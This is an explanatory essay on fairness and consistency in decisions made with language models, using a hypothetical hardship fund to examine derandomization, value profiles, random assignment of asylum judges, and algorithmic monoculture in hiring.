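Two later papers remove randomness while preserving accuracy, but neither considers individual fairness. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) studies classifiers that must perform well on several populations at once. It reports a strong negative result about derandomizing earlier classifiers, and gives an algorithm that builds a fixed classifier from a randomized one. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives a method that makes all its random choices once and keeps them, so the same case always gets the same label. The error guarantee stays the same under certain assumptions about how cases are distributed.

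Removing randomness can also make decisions less accurate when they must be fair between groups. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) gives an example in which the only fixed rules that satisfy statistical parity are accepting everyone and accepting no one. Each has an error of ½, while a random rule that also satisfies parity has an error of ⅜. In a large population, a hash of application numbers could recover most of that advantage, but again only by using a detail irrelevant to the case.

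An institution could draw Zuo and Khalili's random pass mark once and keep it as a shared threshold. But the jump between neighbours would then return for everyone who applied after the draw.

### What the fund gains by keeping the draw

Keeping the draw ends the advantage that Ben got from applying five times, and an official who reruns a refusal gets another refusal.

The protection is weaker if people can change the input. Cotter and colleagues warn that a spammer could defeat a hashed filter with copies that differ only in their spacing, because each would hash to a new number. A grant applicant could do the same by moving a comma. Fixing the random numbers used in the language model's sampling would probably have this weakness too, since a small change to a letter can alter the text the model generates. Hashing only the verified facts prevents applicants from getting a new number by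 changing their wording. Better prose could still raise f(x) itself, which would help applicants just below their threshold.

Whether an applicant is paid still depends on a number unrelated to need. Suppose the fund draws a shared threshold of 0.7. It refuses all 1,000 applicants although 60% of assessors would pay them, and the same policy would have paid all of them if the number had been 0.5. Cotter and colleagues credit the computer scientist Nathan Srebro with observing that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one isn't necessarily an improvement.

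The shared threshold in effect sets how much support from assessors an application needs. The fund could choose that level deliberately and give applicants a reason for it. Drawing it at random makes sense only if one accepts the argument for lottery voting. Even that argument is weak for the separate hash, which is like paying the 600 applicants whose surnames come first in the alphabet, except that nobody can tell in advance which surnames will do well.

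The problem gets worse over time. People who apply on the day of the draw at least had a 60% chance that morning. Someone who falls into debt three years later faces a rule that was settled before they applied, so their chance is either 0 or 1. A new draw every year would give later applicants a chance, but people with the same facts might then get different answers in different years. The fund has to choose how long like cases must be treated alike, and the mathematics doesn't help with that choice.

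### Storing decisions instead of thresholds

All three random methods need f(x) as a number. If the model reasons before answering, the fund can only estimate that number from repeated runs. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so if the true rate is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.58, the estimate would fall below the threshold about three times in ten. Two applicants with the same facts could then get different answers even though they share a threshold. The fund can avoid this by estimating the rate once for each set of facts and keeping the result.

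Storing the decisions themselves would be simpler. The first time a set of facts appears, the fund runs the model once and records the answer. That first applicant has a 60% chance of a grant, and everyone who later applies with the same facts gets the same answer. The effect is the same as hashing the facts.

A stored decision also stays the same when the model changes, whereas a stored threshold may produce a different decision. If an update moves the acceptance rate from 0.61 to 0.58 and the threshold is 0.6, every applicant with those facts goes from a grant to a refusal. Auditors can also read a list of stored decisions and compare the entries. They would soon find the method's main weakness, that £500 and £510 of arrears count as different facts and can get opposite answers. The fund would need to group amounts into bands, and people on either side of a boundary would still be treated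 as different cases.

Storing a decision also preserves any mistake in it. If an appeal shows that an entry is wrong, the fund should change it for everyone with the same facts, including people it has already refused.

### Who may set, see and change the seed

Software generates its random-looking choices, such as the shared threshold or the hash function, from a number called a seed. Whoever controls the seed can control the decisions. Wu and colleagues assume that the designer publishes the list of possible rules and promises to pick one uniformly at random, but applicants have no way to check that the designer keeps this promise.

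Suppose an official wants the fund to pay Ben and refuse Anna, and the fund hashes their applications separately. Each seed has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 probability of producing that result, so an official who can try ten seeds before choosing one has a 94% chance of finding one that does. This has the same effect as rerunning the model until it gives the desired result, but it is harder to detect because the final rule is repeatable and every other applicant's decision looks equally random.

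The person who decides cases should therefore not choose the seed. The fund could announce in advance that it will use the winning numbers of a particular national lottery draw, held after applications close. Nobody at the fund could then influence the seed, and anyone could check it afterwards.

Applicants can exploit the seed if they know it before they apply. If the hash is computed from the letter's text, an applicant could write 20 versions, compute the threshold for each and submit the one with the lowest. An applicant whom only 10% of assessors would accept would then have an 88% chance of having at least one version that passes. A limit of one application per person wouldn't prevent this.

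Wu and colleagues show that a fair rule reduces the incentive to alter an application. If the metric measures what an alteration costs the applicant, the most anyone can gain is (α − 1) times that cost, plus β. This maximum gain is practically zero with a shared threshold and an originally fair model, but it can be half the cost with the locality-sensitive hash. Both figures are averages over the possible draws, so they apply only while applicants don't know which rule the fund drew. Once they know, someone just below a threshold may be able to turn a refusal into a grant at almost no cost.

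Permanent secrecy would be worse, because refused applicants would have to trust that the fund drew the number honestly and used the same one for everybody. If the fund keeps its rule for a year and accepts applications throughout, it can't publish the seed until the year ends. At the start, it could give the seed to an outside auditor and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a code that reveals nothing useful about a long random seed but would no longer match if anyone changed the seed. When the fund publishes the seed, applicants can check it against the fingerprint.

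Changing the seed changes the draw for every future applicant, so the fund should do it only on dates set in advance. If a seed leaks, the fund will have to change it early. It should then keep the old decisions on file, so that people it has already refused don't get a second draw by reapplying when they hear about the leak.

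## Can fixed value profiles preserve diversity?

The hardship fund can make its decisions repeatable by storing an answer for each set of facts. Another proposal is to fix the decision-maker's values. A value profile describes what a person or group cares about, such as "puts children's needs before debts", and a language model given that profile answers as someone with those values would. If six in ten profiles lead to paying the standard application, each decision-maker can be consistent while the group reproduces the spread of human decisions.

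The profile could belong to a user, an operator (an organization that runs the model, such as the fund), or one of several copies of the model that an operator runs side by side. These arrangements treat applicants very differently, but all require profiles that predict what people would decide.

### Writing profiles from past judgements

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built from two language models. An encoder reads some of a person's past judgements and writes a profile in plain English. A decoder then reads the profile and a new case, and gives a probability for each possible answer. For the case "Choosing not to get a vaccine", the decoder gave "moral" a probability of 92% when the profile stressed individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% when the profile put the collective good first.

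They tested the system on six sets of forced-choice judgements on subjects such as political opinion, hate speech and toxic conversation. To measure how much a profile reveals about a person, they used the penalty −ln q, where q is the probability that the decoder gave to the person's actual answer. Suppose assessors split 60/40 on a grant application. A decoder that knows nothing about the assessor can't achieve an average penalty below 0.673. If a profile let the decoder give 90% to each assessor's actual answer, the penalty would fall to 0.105. The difference, 0.568, is the usable information in the profile.

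On the four larger datasets, the best profiles kept more than 70% of the usable information in the past judgements they summarized, though those judgements may contain much less than there is to know about the person. In one of these datasets, the "raters" are individual values, rights and duties, so only three test the method on people. Demographic details generally added little, except in the political survey, where political affiliation was highly predictive.

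An operator wouldn't need a profile for every member of the public. Sorensen and colleagues also sorted people into groups that share a profile. For political opinions and toxic conversation, eight shared profiles predicted people's answers roughly as well as individual profiles did. For hate speech and moral judgements, grouping preserved much less of the information, but still at least 20%.

The profiles can capture different kinds of disagreement. In the political survey, the groups largely separated liberals from conservatives, although the encoder had no demographic information. In the toxicity data, the two main groups differed in how easily they took offence, which is closer to a difference in severity than in values. A fund that found a similar pattern among its assessors would therefore still have to decide whether its policy allows both levels of severity.

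### Why a profile alone doesn't make decisions consistent

The decoder outputs probabilities, so a model that samples from them can give different answers to the same application even when the profile is fixed. Suppose the fund has ten profiles. Six accept the standard application with probability 0.8 and four accept it with probability 0.3, for an average of 0.6. If the fund runs this application twice with the same randomly chosen profile, the answers differ 36% of the time. With a new randomly chosen profile for each run, they would differ 48% of the time, so fixing the profile removes only a quarter of the inconsistency.

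The fund could remove the rest by always using each profile's more likely answer, so that six profiles always accept and four always refuse. But as with replacing each assessor's varying answers with their usual one, this preserves the spread only if people disagree because of lasting differences and the profiles describe those differences.

Sorensen and colleagues found that the decoder's probabilities were well calibrated, so when it gave an answer a 70% probability, people chose it about 70% of the time. They also used 100 profiles to simulate a population and predict how often two people would agree about a given case. The predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation in real agreement. The real figures were unreliable because only about five people had judged each case. Even so, the result is a poor basis for deciding which applications are contentious.

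### Fresh profiles, reward models and simulated juries

Russo and colleagues use profiles to narrow the gap they measured on Reddit dilemmas, but they draw a new profile for every answer. They sorted the values people mentioned when explaining their judgements into 60 categories, such as honesty and autonomy, and estimated how often each came up for each topic. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, draws a few values at random according to those frequencies, gives each a weight, and prompts the model to judge the dilemma by those values.

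This cut the average gap between the models' answers and people's from 22 percentage points to 8, which they report as a 64.3% improvement. On the most contested dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The models also drew on a wider range of values. The share of mentions that went to their ten most-mentioned values fell from 81.6% to 51.3%, compared with 35.2% for people.

The 5-point figure is puzzling because, with samples this small, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 10 points on an evenly split dilemma. The overall figure of 8 points is also about as low as we could expect given chance variation. The value frequencies came from explanations of the same set of dilemmas, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on new ones.

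Even if the gains hold up, Dynamic Moral Profiling doesn't give anyone a lasting profile. Someone who asks about the same dilemma twice may get opposite verdicts because the second answer comes from different values. Russo and colleagues acknowledge that users often see only one reply, so they may never notice the variety.

The reward models that Halpern and colleagues train are better suited to consistency, because each one always ranks a given pair of responses in the same order. In tests on four datasets, one of which used scores from models in place of human judgements, a set of two to four reward models generally matched the split among annotators more closely than any single one could. The gains tapered off at around six models.

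A small set can work because copying the preferences of a few randomly chosen annotators is as accurate as surveying that many people. If 60% of annotators would accept an application, copying 25 of them gives a typical error of about 10 percentage points. But Halpern and colleagues measure how the reward models rank responses, and a language model trained on one of these reward models may not always follow its ranking.

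An older method also models individual people but produces one verdict. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system on toxicity ratings of 107,620 social media comments by 17,280 people. An operator specifies characteristics, such as gender or political affiliation, for the members of a jury, usually twelve people. The software draws matching people from the data, predicts how each would vote, and repeats this with many juries. It then returns the verdict of the median jury.

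If 60% of eligible jurors would accept a grant application, about two-thirds of juries of twelve would have a majority in favor, and about a sixth would tie. The median jury accepts, so the fund would pay all 1,000 applicants. Simulated juries therefore give consistent decisions without reproducing the spread of human decisions. Gordon and colleagues intended this, because they think someone who has to act on a disagreement needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many people disagree.

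### Matching sets of answers as well as single answers

Lasting profiles have an advantage over independent sampling when people's answers to different questions go together. Suppose half the public would have the fund help with both rent arrears and heating debts, and the other half would have it help with neither. A model could match the public on each question and still give combinations of answers that nobody holds:

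| Source of the answers | Yes on rent | Yes on heating | Yes on one and no on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A separate random draw for each question | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two profiles: yes to both, and no to both | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two profiles: yes only on rent, and yes only on heating | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The problem grows with the number of questions. If the public divided into the same two equal camps on ten questions, only 0.2% of respondents simulated with independent draws would side with one camp on all ten, and a researcher would conclude that the public had no factions.

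The last row of the table shows the risk of building profiles from only the share of people who said yes to each question: developers can't tell from those shares which answers belong together. If shares p and q say yes to two questions, the share who say yes to both can be anywhere from p + q − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) to the smaller of p and q. When both shares are 60%, between 20% and 60% of people could have said yes to both, while drawing each answer independently would give 36%.

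Jo's training matches one question at a time, so it doesn't address this. Halpern and colleagues' method doesn't solve it either, because it also learns only from shares. Each reward model would represent a coherent view, but it might not be one that any real person holds.

Profiles written from several judgements by the same person should do better. But Sorensen and colleagues score predictions one answer at a time, so their results don't show whether a simulated person's answers fit together. Vague profiles would also bring back some of the mixed answers. If a profile makes yes 90% likely on each of two questions and the model samples the answers separately, 18% of the pairs will be mixed.

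This coherence matters to a researcher simulating a survey and to a user who relies on a model's advice for months, but it does not benefit someone who applies for a single grant.

### Profiles for users, operators and copies

The user's own value profile is a good basis for advice. Suppose two people ask whether to lend money to a brother who hasn't repaid an earlier loan. The first puts family first and the second values self-reliance, so a model that knows this can advise the first to lend and the second to refuse. The model doesn't draw its answers at random, so each person gets the same answer if they ask again. If the users are representative of the public and their profiles are accurate, the advice across all users will also reflect how the public is divided.

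Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people read and change their profiles. Someone who reads "puts loyalty above honesty" in their profile might correct a wrong guess, or decide to care more about honesty. This suits advice well, because the person who chooses the values also makes the decision. It would suit grant awards poorly, because applicants could choose the profile most likely to get them funded.

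Operator profiles are more plausible for grants. In a region with ten hardship funds, six could use profiles that lead them to accept the standard application, and four could use profiles that lead them to refuse it. Each fund would treat identical applicants alike and could publish its view of hardship. An applicant refused by one fund could try another.

If each fund handles a tenth of the applications, 60% succeed on their first attempt. If one fund handles 90% and the other nine share the rest equally, with the profiles still divided six to four, about 96% succeed when the large fund's profile accepts them and about 7% when it refuses them. The success rate then depends almost entirely on that one profile.

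Applying to more than one fund also changes how many applicants get a grant. Applicants who try two of the ten funds, chosen at random, have an 87% chance of at least one grant, and anyone who tries five is certain to get one. People with the time and knowledge to keep applying have the same advantage here as with a model that samples a new decision each time.

The fund could instead run ten copies of the model, six with accepting profiles and four with refusing ones, and send each application to a copy at random. Each copy would be consistent, but Anna's application might go to an accepting copy and Ben's to a refusing one. Because the assignment is random, two applicants with identical facts would still get different answers 48% of the time, the same rate as with separate random draws.

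Copies do have some advantages over a fresh draw. The fund could send Ben back to the same copy if he reapplied, so he would gain nothing by trying again. It could also tell him which values led to his refusal, and the copy's decisions would be consistent across different kinds of application. But the fund still couldn't give him a reason for sending him to that copy instead of Anna's.

### Asylum judges as fixed profiles

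American immigration courts already work much like the ten copies. Within a court, a clerk assigns nearly all asylum cases to judges at random. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, studied 140,000 decisions by 225 of these judges, made between January 2000 and August 2004. They compared judges in the same court who heard cases from the same country:

| Court and applicants' nationality | A judge with a low grant rate | Average for the court | A judge with a high grant rate |
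|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 36% | 81% |
| Miami, Colombian | 5% | 30% | 88% |
| New York, Albanian | 5% | 67% | 96% |
| San Francisco, Indian | 3% | 52% | 84% |

Random assignment makes these comparisons strong evidence about the judges. TRAC, a nonprofit project that publishes data on the immigration courts, likens it to a drug trial in *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*. If judges hear enough cases, each gets an equivalent mix, so large differences in their grant rates can't come from the strength of the claims. Some of the differences were associated with the judges' backgrounds. For example, female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%.

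The disparities have lasted. In TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), judges' grant rates over the previous six years ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. Unlike the figures in the table, these rates combine applicants from all countries.

Colombians in the Miami court had equal chances in the sense that each could have drawn any of its judges, but few people seem to regard that as equal treatment. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues write that the most important moment in many cases is when the clerk assigns the judge. They quote Robert Jackson, a former attorney general, who told Congress in 1940 that it was repugnant to justice for a judgment to depend largely on the judge's personality.

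They don't conclude that judges with unusual grant rates are wrong, because the average may be wrong. They recommend better training and stronger appeals, and advise against quotas. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* describes a reply by the immigration scholar Stephen Legomsky, who also warns against drastic remedies.

One reason for caution is that a quota would push judges to decide by the average instead of the evidence in front of them. That doesn't apply to the fund's copies, because the fund could quickly give them all the same profile. It would therefore need a positive argument for keeping ten profiles.

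### Stereotypes and guesses

Profiles can misrepresent the people they describe. If a developer tells a model to answer as a 60-year-old woman from a small town, the model may produce a stereotype. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that models given a viewpoint to imitate often give inconsistent or exaggerated answers. Writing a profile in terms of values avoids the assumption that people of the same age or gender think alike.

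But the values are also guesses. An assessor who has refused three applicants with large debts might think that debt is the borrower's responsibility, or that a small grant can't help someone who owes that much. Assessors with these different views would disagree about an applicant with a small debt. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the encoder may select arbitrarily between explanations that fit the same judgements. Their suggestions for future work include asking people how well their profiles represent them.

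Halpern and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about lasting profiles: people's preferences depend heavily on context. An assessor may be strict about debt in rent cases but lenient in medical ones. A longer profile could include such exceptions, but a system with only eight profiles for a whole population would have to omit most of them.

### Profiles chosen for advantage

When an operator chooses a profile, it also chooses what it will pay for. A fund that is short of money could adopt a strict profile to save money and claim that the choice reflects its values. If three of the six accepting funds did this, only 30% of first applications would succeed, even though public opinion hadn't changed.

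The choice can matter even when the people making it mean well. Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The share of non-white jurors in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and the share of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. This changed 14% of the classifications. The software can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision, which helps people understand close cases but would also help anyone seeking a particular answer.

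Whoever controls the whole pool has even more power. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that the American government replaced much of the immigration bench. In fiscal years 2025 and 2026, 279 judges resigned or were fired, equal to 38% of the number employed beforehand. In June 2026, judges denied 94.1% of asylum cases. The new appointments can't explain the whole increase, since denials had been rising for years and policies and caseloads also affect the rate. But random assignment offers little protection once nearly every judge an applicant could be assigned is likely to deny asylum.

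A fund that says its profiles represent the public should therefore let someone else select them. It could choose members of the public at random, have the encoder write profiles from their judgements, and let them correct the results. The fund would then no longer be choosing the values, but applicants would still need to know how it assigns the profiles.

### Hidden assignment

Asylum seekers can find out who their judge is, and TRAC publishes each judge's denial rate. But an applicant to the fund would probably see only a letter, with no sign that nine other copies existed or that six of the ten would have paid.

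Secrecy would also make abuse easier. An official could raise favored applicants' chances from 60% to 100% by sending them to accepting copies, and every copy would still appear perfectly consistent. The fund should record which profile decided each case and publish the grant rates by profile. An auditor could then check whether the assignments were random. Suppose 500 applicants had foreign names and 500 didn't. Under random assignment, the shares of the two groups sent to refusing copies would differ by more than 6 percentage points only about one time in twenty.

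Publishing the rates would encourage applicants to look for a lenient copy. The fund could prevent this by assigning each applicant to one copy and keeping that assignment even if they withdraw and reapply.

### When the model changes

A profile is text, so its effect depends on the model that reads it. The profile "Gives weight to debts but makes allowance for children" might lead one version of a model to pay an applicant and the next version to refuse. The operator would still be using the same profile, but applicants with the same facts would get different decisions before and after the update.

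The same decision-makers can also decide differently over time. TRAC followed 130 immigration judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points. Their cases and the government's policies also changed, so this isn't a pure measure of how the judges' views changed.

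The fund could detect drift by running a fixed set of test applications before every update. It would have to compare the results for each profile, because changes can cancel out in the total. Suppose one accepting copy starts to refuse the standard application and one refusing copy starts to accept it. Six copies in ten still accept, but the fifth of applicants assigned to those two copies now get the opposite answer.

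If a profile's answers change under a new model, the fund could keep using the old model for as long as the developer offers it, or reword the profile until the old answers return. Rewording may work for the test cases but fail on others. Enough rewording would also turn a readable statement of someone's values into instructions tuned to one model, and that person might no longer recognize the profile.

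## Does one consistent decision-maker shut the same people out everywhere?

A hardship fund that keeps its model's answers stable treats people in the same circumstances alike from one year to the next. But if every fund in the region uses that model, a person whom one fund refuses will get the same answer from the others. Researchers have studied this problem most in hiring.

Suppose five employers screen candidates for interview, and each accepts a candidate with probability 0.6. If they decide independently, all five reject the candidate with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If they share one verdict, the probability is 40%. For 100 candidates, the expected results are:

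| Employers that accept the candidate | Independent decisions | One shared verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40 |
| One or two | 31 | 0 |
| Three or four | 60 | 0 |
| All five | 8 | 60 |

The employers issue about 300 acceptances either way, but when they share a verdict, the same 60 people receive all of them. The other 40 experience systemic exclusion, meaning every decision-maker in a field rejects them. Researchers call the cause algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that over 60% of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, in 2023.

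### When everyone uses the same arbitrary rule

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who warned in 2022 of "algorithmic leviathans", begin by arguing that a single employer's arbitrary decision doesn't wrong the person it rejects. They imagine a hiring manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces. The manager is choosing badly by the company's own standards, but while a company owes applicants some things, such as not rejecting them because of their race, it doesn't owe them an efficient hiring process.

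Creel and Hellman take the same view of treating like cases alike. If a company hires one of two equally skilled workers and overlooks the other, its selection method could be better, but they don't think the second worker has a moral complaint. That may be right about a private company. But the hardship fund has a published policy, and Creel and Hellman accept that an institution may wrong applicants if it departs from criteria it promised to use.

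Creel and Hellman judge the shoelace rule differently when every company adopts it. Someone with plain laces then can't get an interview anywhere. Exclusion from a whole field of work is a serious harm that requires a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even a rule that helps companies hire well might not justify so much harm. Creel and Hellman therefore object less to a decision being arbitrary than to it being repeated across a field.

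Machine learning can spread such rules without anyone intending it. One image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Similarly, if the few graduates of one college in a data set happened to be poor employees, a hiring model might learn to reject everyone from that college. Companies that train separate models on the same data could all make this mistake, so breaking up a dominant vendor might not be enough to prevent it.

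Creel and Hellman suggest keeping several models of similar accuracy and picking one at random for each decision. Suppose ten candidates are well qualified, and two models each find nine of them, with the first missing Juan and the second missing Alice. If five employers all use the first model, Juan gets no interviews. If each employer picks a model at random, Juan has an even chance of an interview at each one, and all five reject him only 3% of the time. The employers lose no accuracy, because neither model is better than the other.

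### Lotteries for scarce places

Creel later developed this idea with two computer scientists. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that institutions should often use chance to allocate jobs, benefits and medical treatment when more people deserve them than can receive them. One of their reasons is Broome's argument for lotteries.

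Their other reason is that predictions are less certain than a ranking makes them look. In a census data set that researchers use to test income predictions, 95% of people share their recorded characteristics with both high earners and low earners. A fixed model will make the same mistakes about such people every time. Early mistakes can also lead to later ones, since someone who misses out on a first job has less experience to offer the next employer.

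The simplest of their methods is Broome's weighted lottery, in which each person's chance is proportional to their score. A partial lottery sacrifices fewer good choices because it gives some places to the people with the highest scores and draws lots near the cut-off. With 250 places for 1,000 people, the top 125 would get places outright, and the next 250 would compete in a weighted lottery for the other 125. In simulations where most scores were near the average, the partial lottery reduced the expected share of good choices by about 2%. It reduced systemic exclusion by more than 20% when three or more institutions used it.

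Jain and colleagues also tested their methods on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. The aim was to offer job-search help and training to people who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. They selected the quarter of people with the highest predicted risk, and 63.3% of those selected stayed unemployed that long. Choosing people at random would have been right 44% of the time, so the predictions were useful but often wrong.

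To find out which predictions were least certain, the researchers trained 11 versions of each model on different random halves of the training data. If all 11 versions put someone in the top quarter, that person got a place. The others entered a lottery, and their chances depended on how many versions had selected them.

| Type of model | Places decided by lottery | Correct choices without lottery | Correct choices with lottery |
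|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% |

The decision tree results are the best argument for a lottery. All 11 versions of the tree selected the same people for only about a quarter of the places, even though their training data came from the same records. An office that relied on one tree would have awarded many of the other places based on which records happened to be in that tree's training data. With a lottery, someone not selected by one office's tree could at least succeed at another office.

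Their method for outliers, people unlike most others in the data, is less convincing. It takes any places that outliers would have won and shares them among all the outliers in an equal lottery. In the Swiss test, this split 1% to 3% of the places among 20% of the people, so each outlier had roughly a 1% to 4% chance. That does little for people whose prospects the model can't predict, and it takes places away from the outliers who would otherwise have had them.

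Jain and colleagues reject randomization in criminal justice because a court must judge each defendant on the evidence, not by comparison with other defendants. The same reasoning applies to a hardship fund that can pay everyone. Jain and colleagues also argue that ordinary human inconsistency is not an adequate substitute for a designed lottery, because people's biases can still concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups.

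### Three million applicants at one vendor

Bommasani and colleagues, who include Creel, studied actual recommendations by pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Their data cover 3,372,132 people who made 4,197,168 applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. It recommended applicants who scored above 0.5.

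On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of its applicants independently, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using the rejection rates of the positions people actually applied for, and also found more systemic exclusion than independent decisions would produce.

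Some employers shared a model, but few applicants encountered the same model twice. Repeated rejections seem to have happened mainly because different models gave similar weight to the same game results. Pymetrics kept those results for 330 days and reused them if the person applied again, so an applicant who had played badly had the same scores with the next employer.

Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which the economist Patrick Kline and two colleagues sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The share of applicants whom every company ignored was close to what independent decisions would produce. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the greater overlap at pymetrics may be distinctive to having one vendor assess everyone.

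The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kline's team made its invented applicants equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Suppose half of all candidates are strong, and each employer accepts 80% of strong candidates and 40% of weak ones. Five employers who decide separately would then all reject 3.9% of candidates, rather than the 1% expected if every candidate had the average 60% chance of acceptance. Some of the overlap at pymetrics could therefore come from real differences in suitability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality.

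Their evidence about race doesn't depend on that measure. Under a standard that American regulators use, a selection process may need investigation if a group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which passes the test. But 10.6% of individual positions failed it for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received 14.7% of their applications.

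To test whether people could escape rejection by applying more widely, the researchers had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants. They obtained results for 939 people, and even the person with the fewest recommendations had 52.

Nobody applies for every job, so they also simulated a more realistic search. Each person could apply to the models they had actually faced and to any others that shared an applicant with those, 145 models on average. Averaged across applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models had decided independently. But the person with 52 recommendations would have about a 6% chance of getting none from 25 models picked at random from the 495. A recommendation only gets an applicant considered by a recruiter, so getting a job could take many more applications.

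### The number of jobs stays the same

In the five-employer example, a shared verdict raises the number of people whom everyone rejects from 1 to 40 in every 100. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that this doesn't mean more people end up unemployed. If each employer has 12 jobs and they all share a ranking, the first hires the top 12 candidates, the second hires the next 12, and so on until 60 people have jobs. They would also hire 60 people if they used different rankings, so 40 miss out either way, though monoculture can change which 40.

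The obvious reply is that screening matters in itself, because a person whom every algorithm screens out never gets to impress a recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan compare this person to a sports team that misses the play-offs but had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They concede that an interview can provide confidence and practice, but doubt that it's worth much if it doesn't lead to a job.

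They also question whether monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole ethnic group or gender. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, one biased ranking could put everyone in a small group in the bottom ten, and 90 separate rankings are unlikely to all do that. But people can miss out without being at the bottom of any ranking. If each firm has one job and a different favourite, someone whom every firm ranks second gets nothing. So which system is riskier for a group depends on how biased the algorithms are.

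The objection is more promising if it concerns people's chances. Under a fixed shared ranking, each candidate is certain to get a job or certain not to. With separate algorithms, the result can depend on which firm hires first, so more people have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan aren't persuaded by this version either. Suppose merit entitles one candidate to a 90% chance and another to 10%. Giving the first candidate the job for certain is closer to those chances than tossing a coin, even though a coin toss gives both a chance.

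Their reply works when the ranking reflects merit, but not for Juan, who is as well qualified as Alice and ranks below her only because the employers happened to choose one of two equally good models. An even chance is closer to what candidates like Juan deserve than certain rejection is. The Swiss results suggest that some kinds of model produce many such cases.

Monoculture might also keep the same people out of work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm will take into account new qualifications and recent performance. They add that separate algorithms can also exclude someone repeatedly. If one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms hire A and C. If both rankings reverse the next year, B still misses out. But their first answer assumes that algorithms use up-to-date information, and for most of a year pymetrics reused the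 same game results whatever an applicant had done since.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the worry that employers will stop learning. If every firm relies on the same information and hires whoever looks best, a good candidate with an unlucky start may never get the chance to prove the ranking wrong. In their simulations, separate algorithms identified the best candidates more reliably than one shared algorithm of similar quality. A single algorithm that pooled all the information held by the separate ones identified them about equally well and made better hires during the process. They doubt that such pooling is always practical, since somebody would have to collect what every recruiter knows.

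Their argument about numbers depends on a fixed supply of jobs. As they note, it doesn't apply to film awards, because every jury could honour the same actor. It also doesn't apply to hardship grants if the funds have no spending limit. Suppose five such funds each accept 60% of applicants, and people stop applying once they have a grant. Out of 1,000 people, 600 get a grant if the funds all make the same decisions, and about 990 do if they decide independently. Independent decisions then increase the number of grants, which is good if the additional 390 people are in serious hardship and wasteful if they aren't.

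### Different verdicts, not just different vendors

Language models bought from different companies still make correlated decisions. In one simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), each firm picks a language model at random and accepts the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants were rejected by every firm, compared with 0.3% if the decisions were independent and 75% if all firms shared a single ranking. The simulation doesn't account for whether applicants suited the jobs, so some of those rejections may have been correct.

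*Monocultural Biases* (2026) compares hiring decisions by models from ten providers and reports a systemic exclusion rate of 17.3%. The rate was 5.6% for base models, which haven't had the training that turns a language model into an assistant. This suggests that the training makes models from different providers agree more about whom to reject. Systemic exclusion rates also varied across demographic groups, from 12.2% to 21.7%.

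So the people who get accepted have to vary. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) conclude that having a variety of models, criteria, procedures or decision-makers matters for fairness only if it gives different people access to opportunities. They imagine a rich society in which one algorithm gives 99% of people a good life and excludes a different 1% each year. The single decision-maker in this example doesn't keep shutting out the same people.

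Fixed rules can also provide this variety, as long as institutions use different ones. Suppose five employers consider the same candidates, who are divided equally into five types, A to E. The first employer always rejects types A and B, the second always rejects B and C, and so on until the fifth, which always rejects E and A. Each employer accepts 60% of candidates and treats identical candidates identically, yet every candidate gets three acceptances. If each employer instead accepted 60% at random, independently of the others, about 1% of candidates would be rejected by all five.

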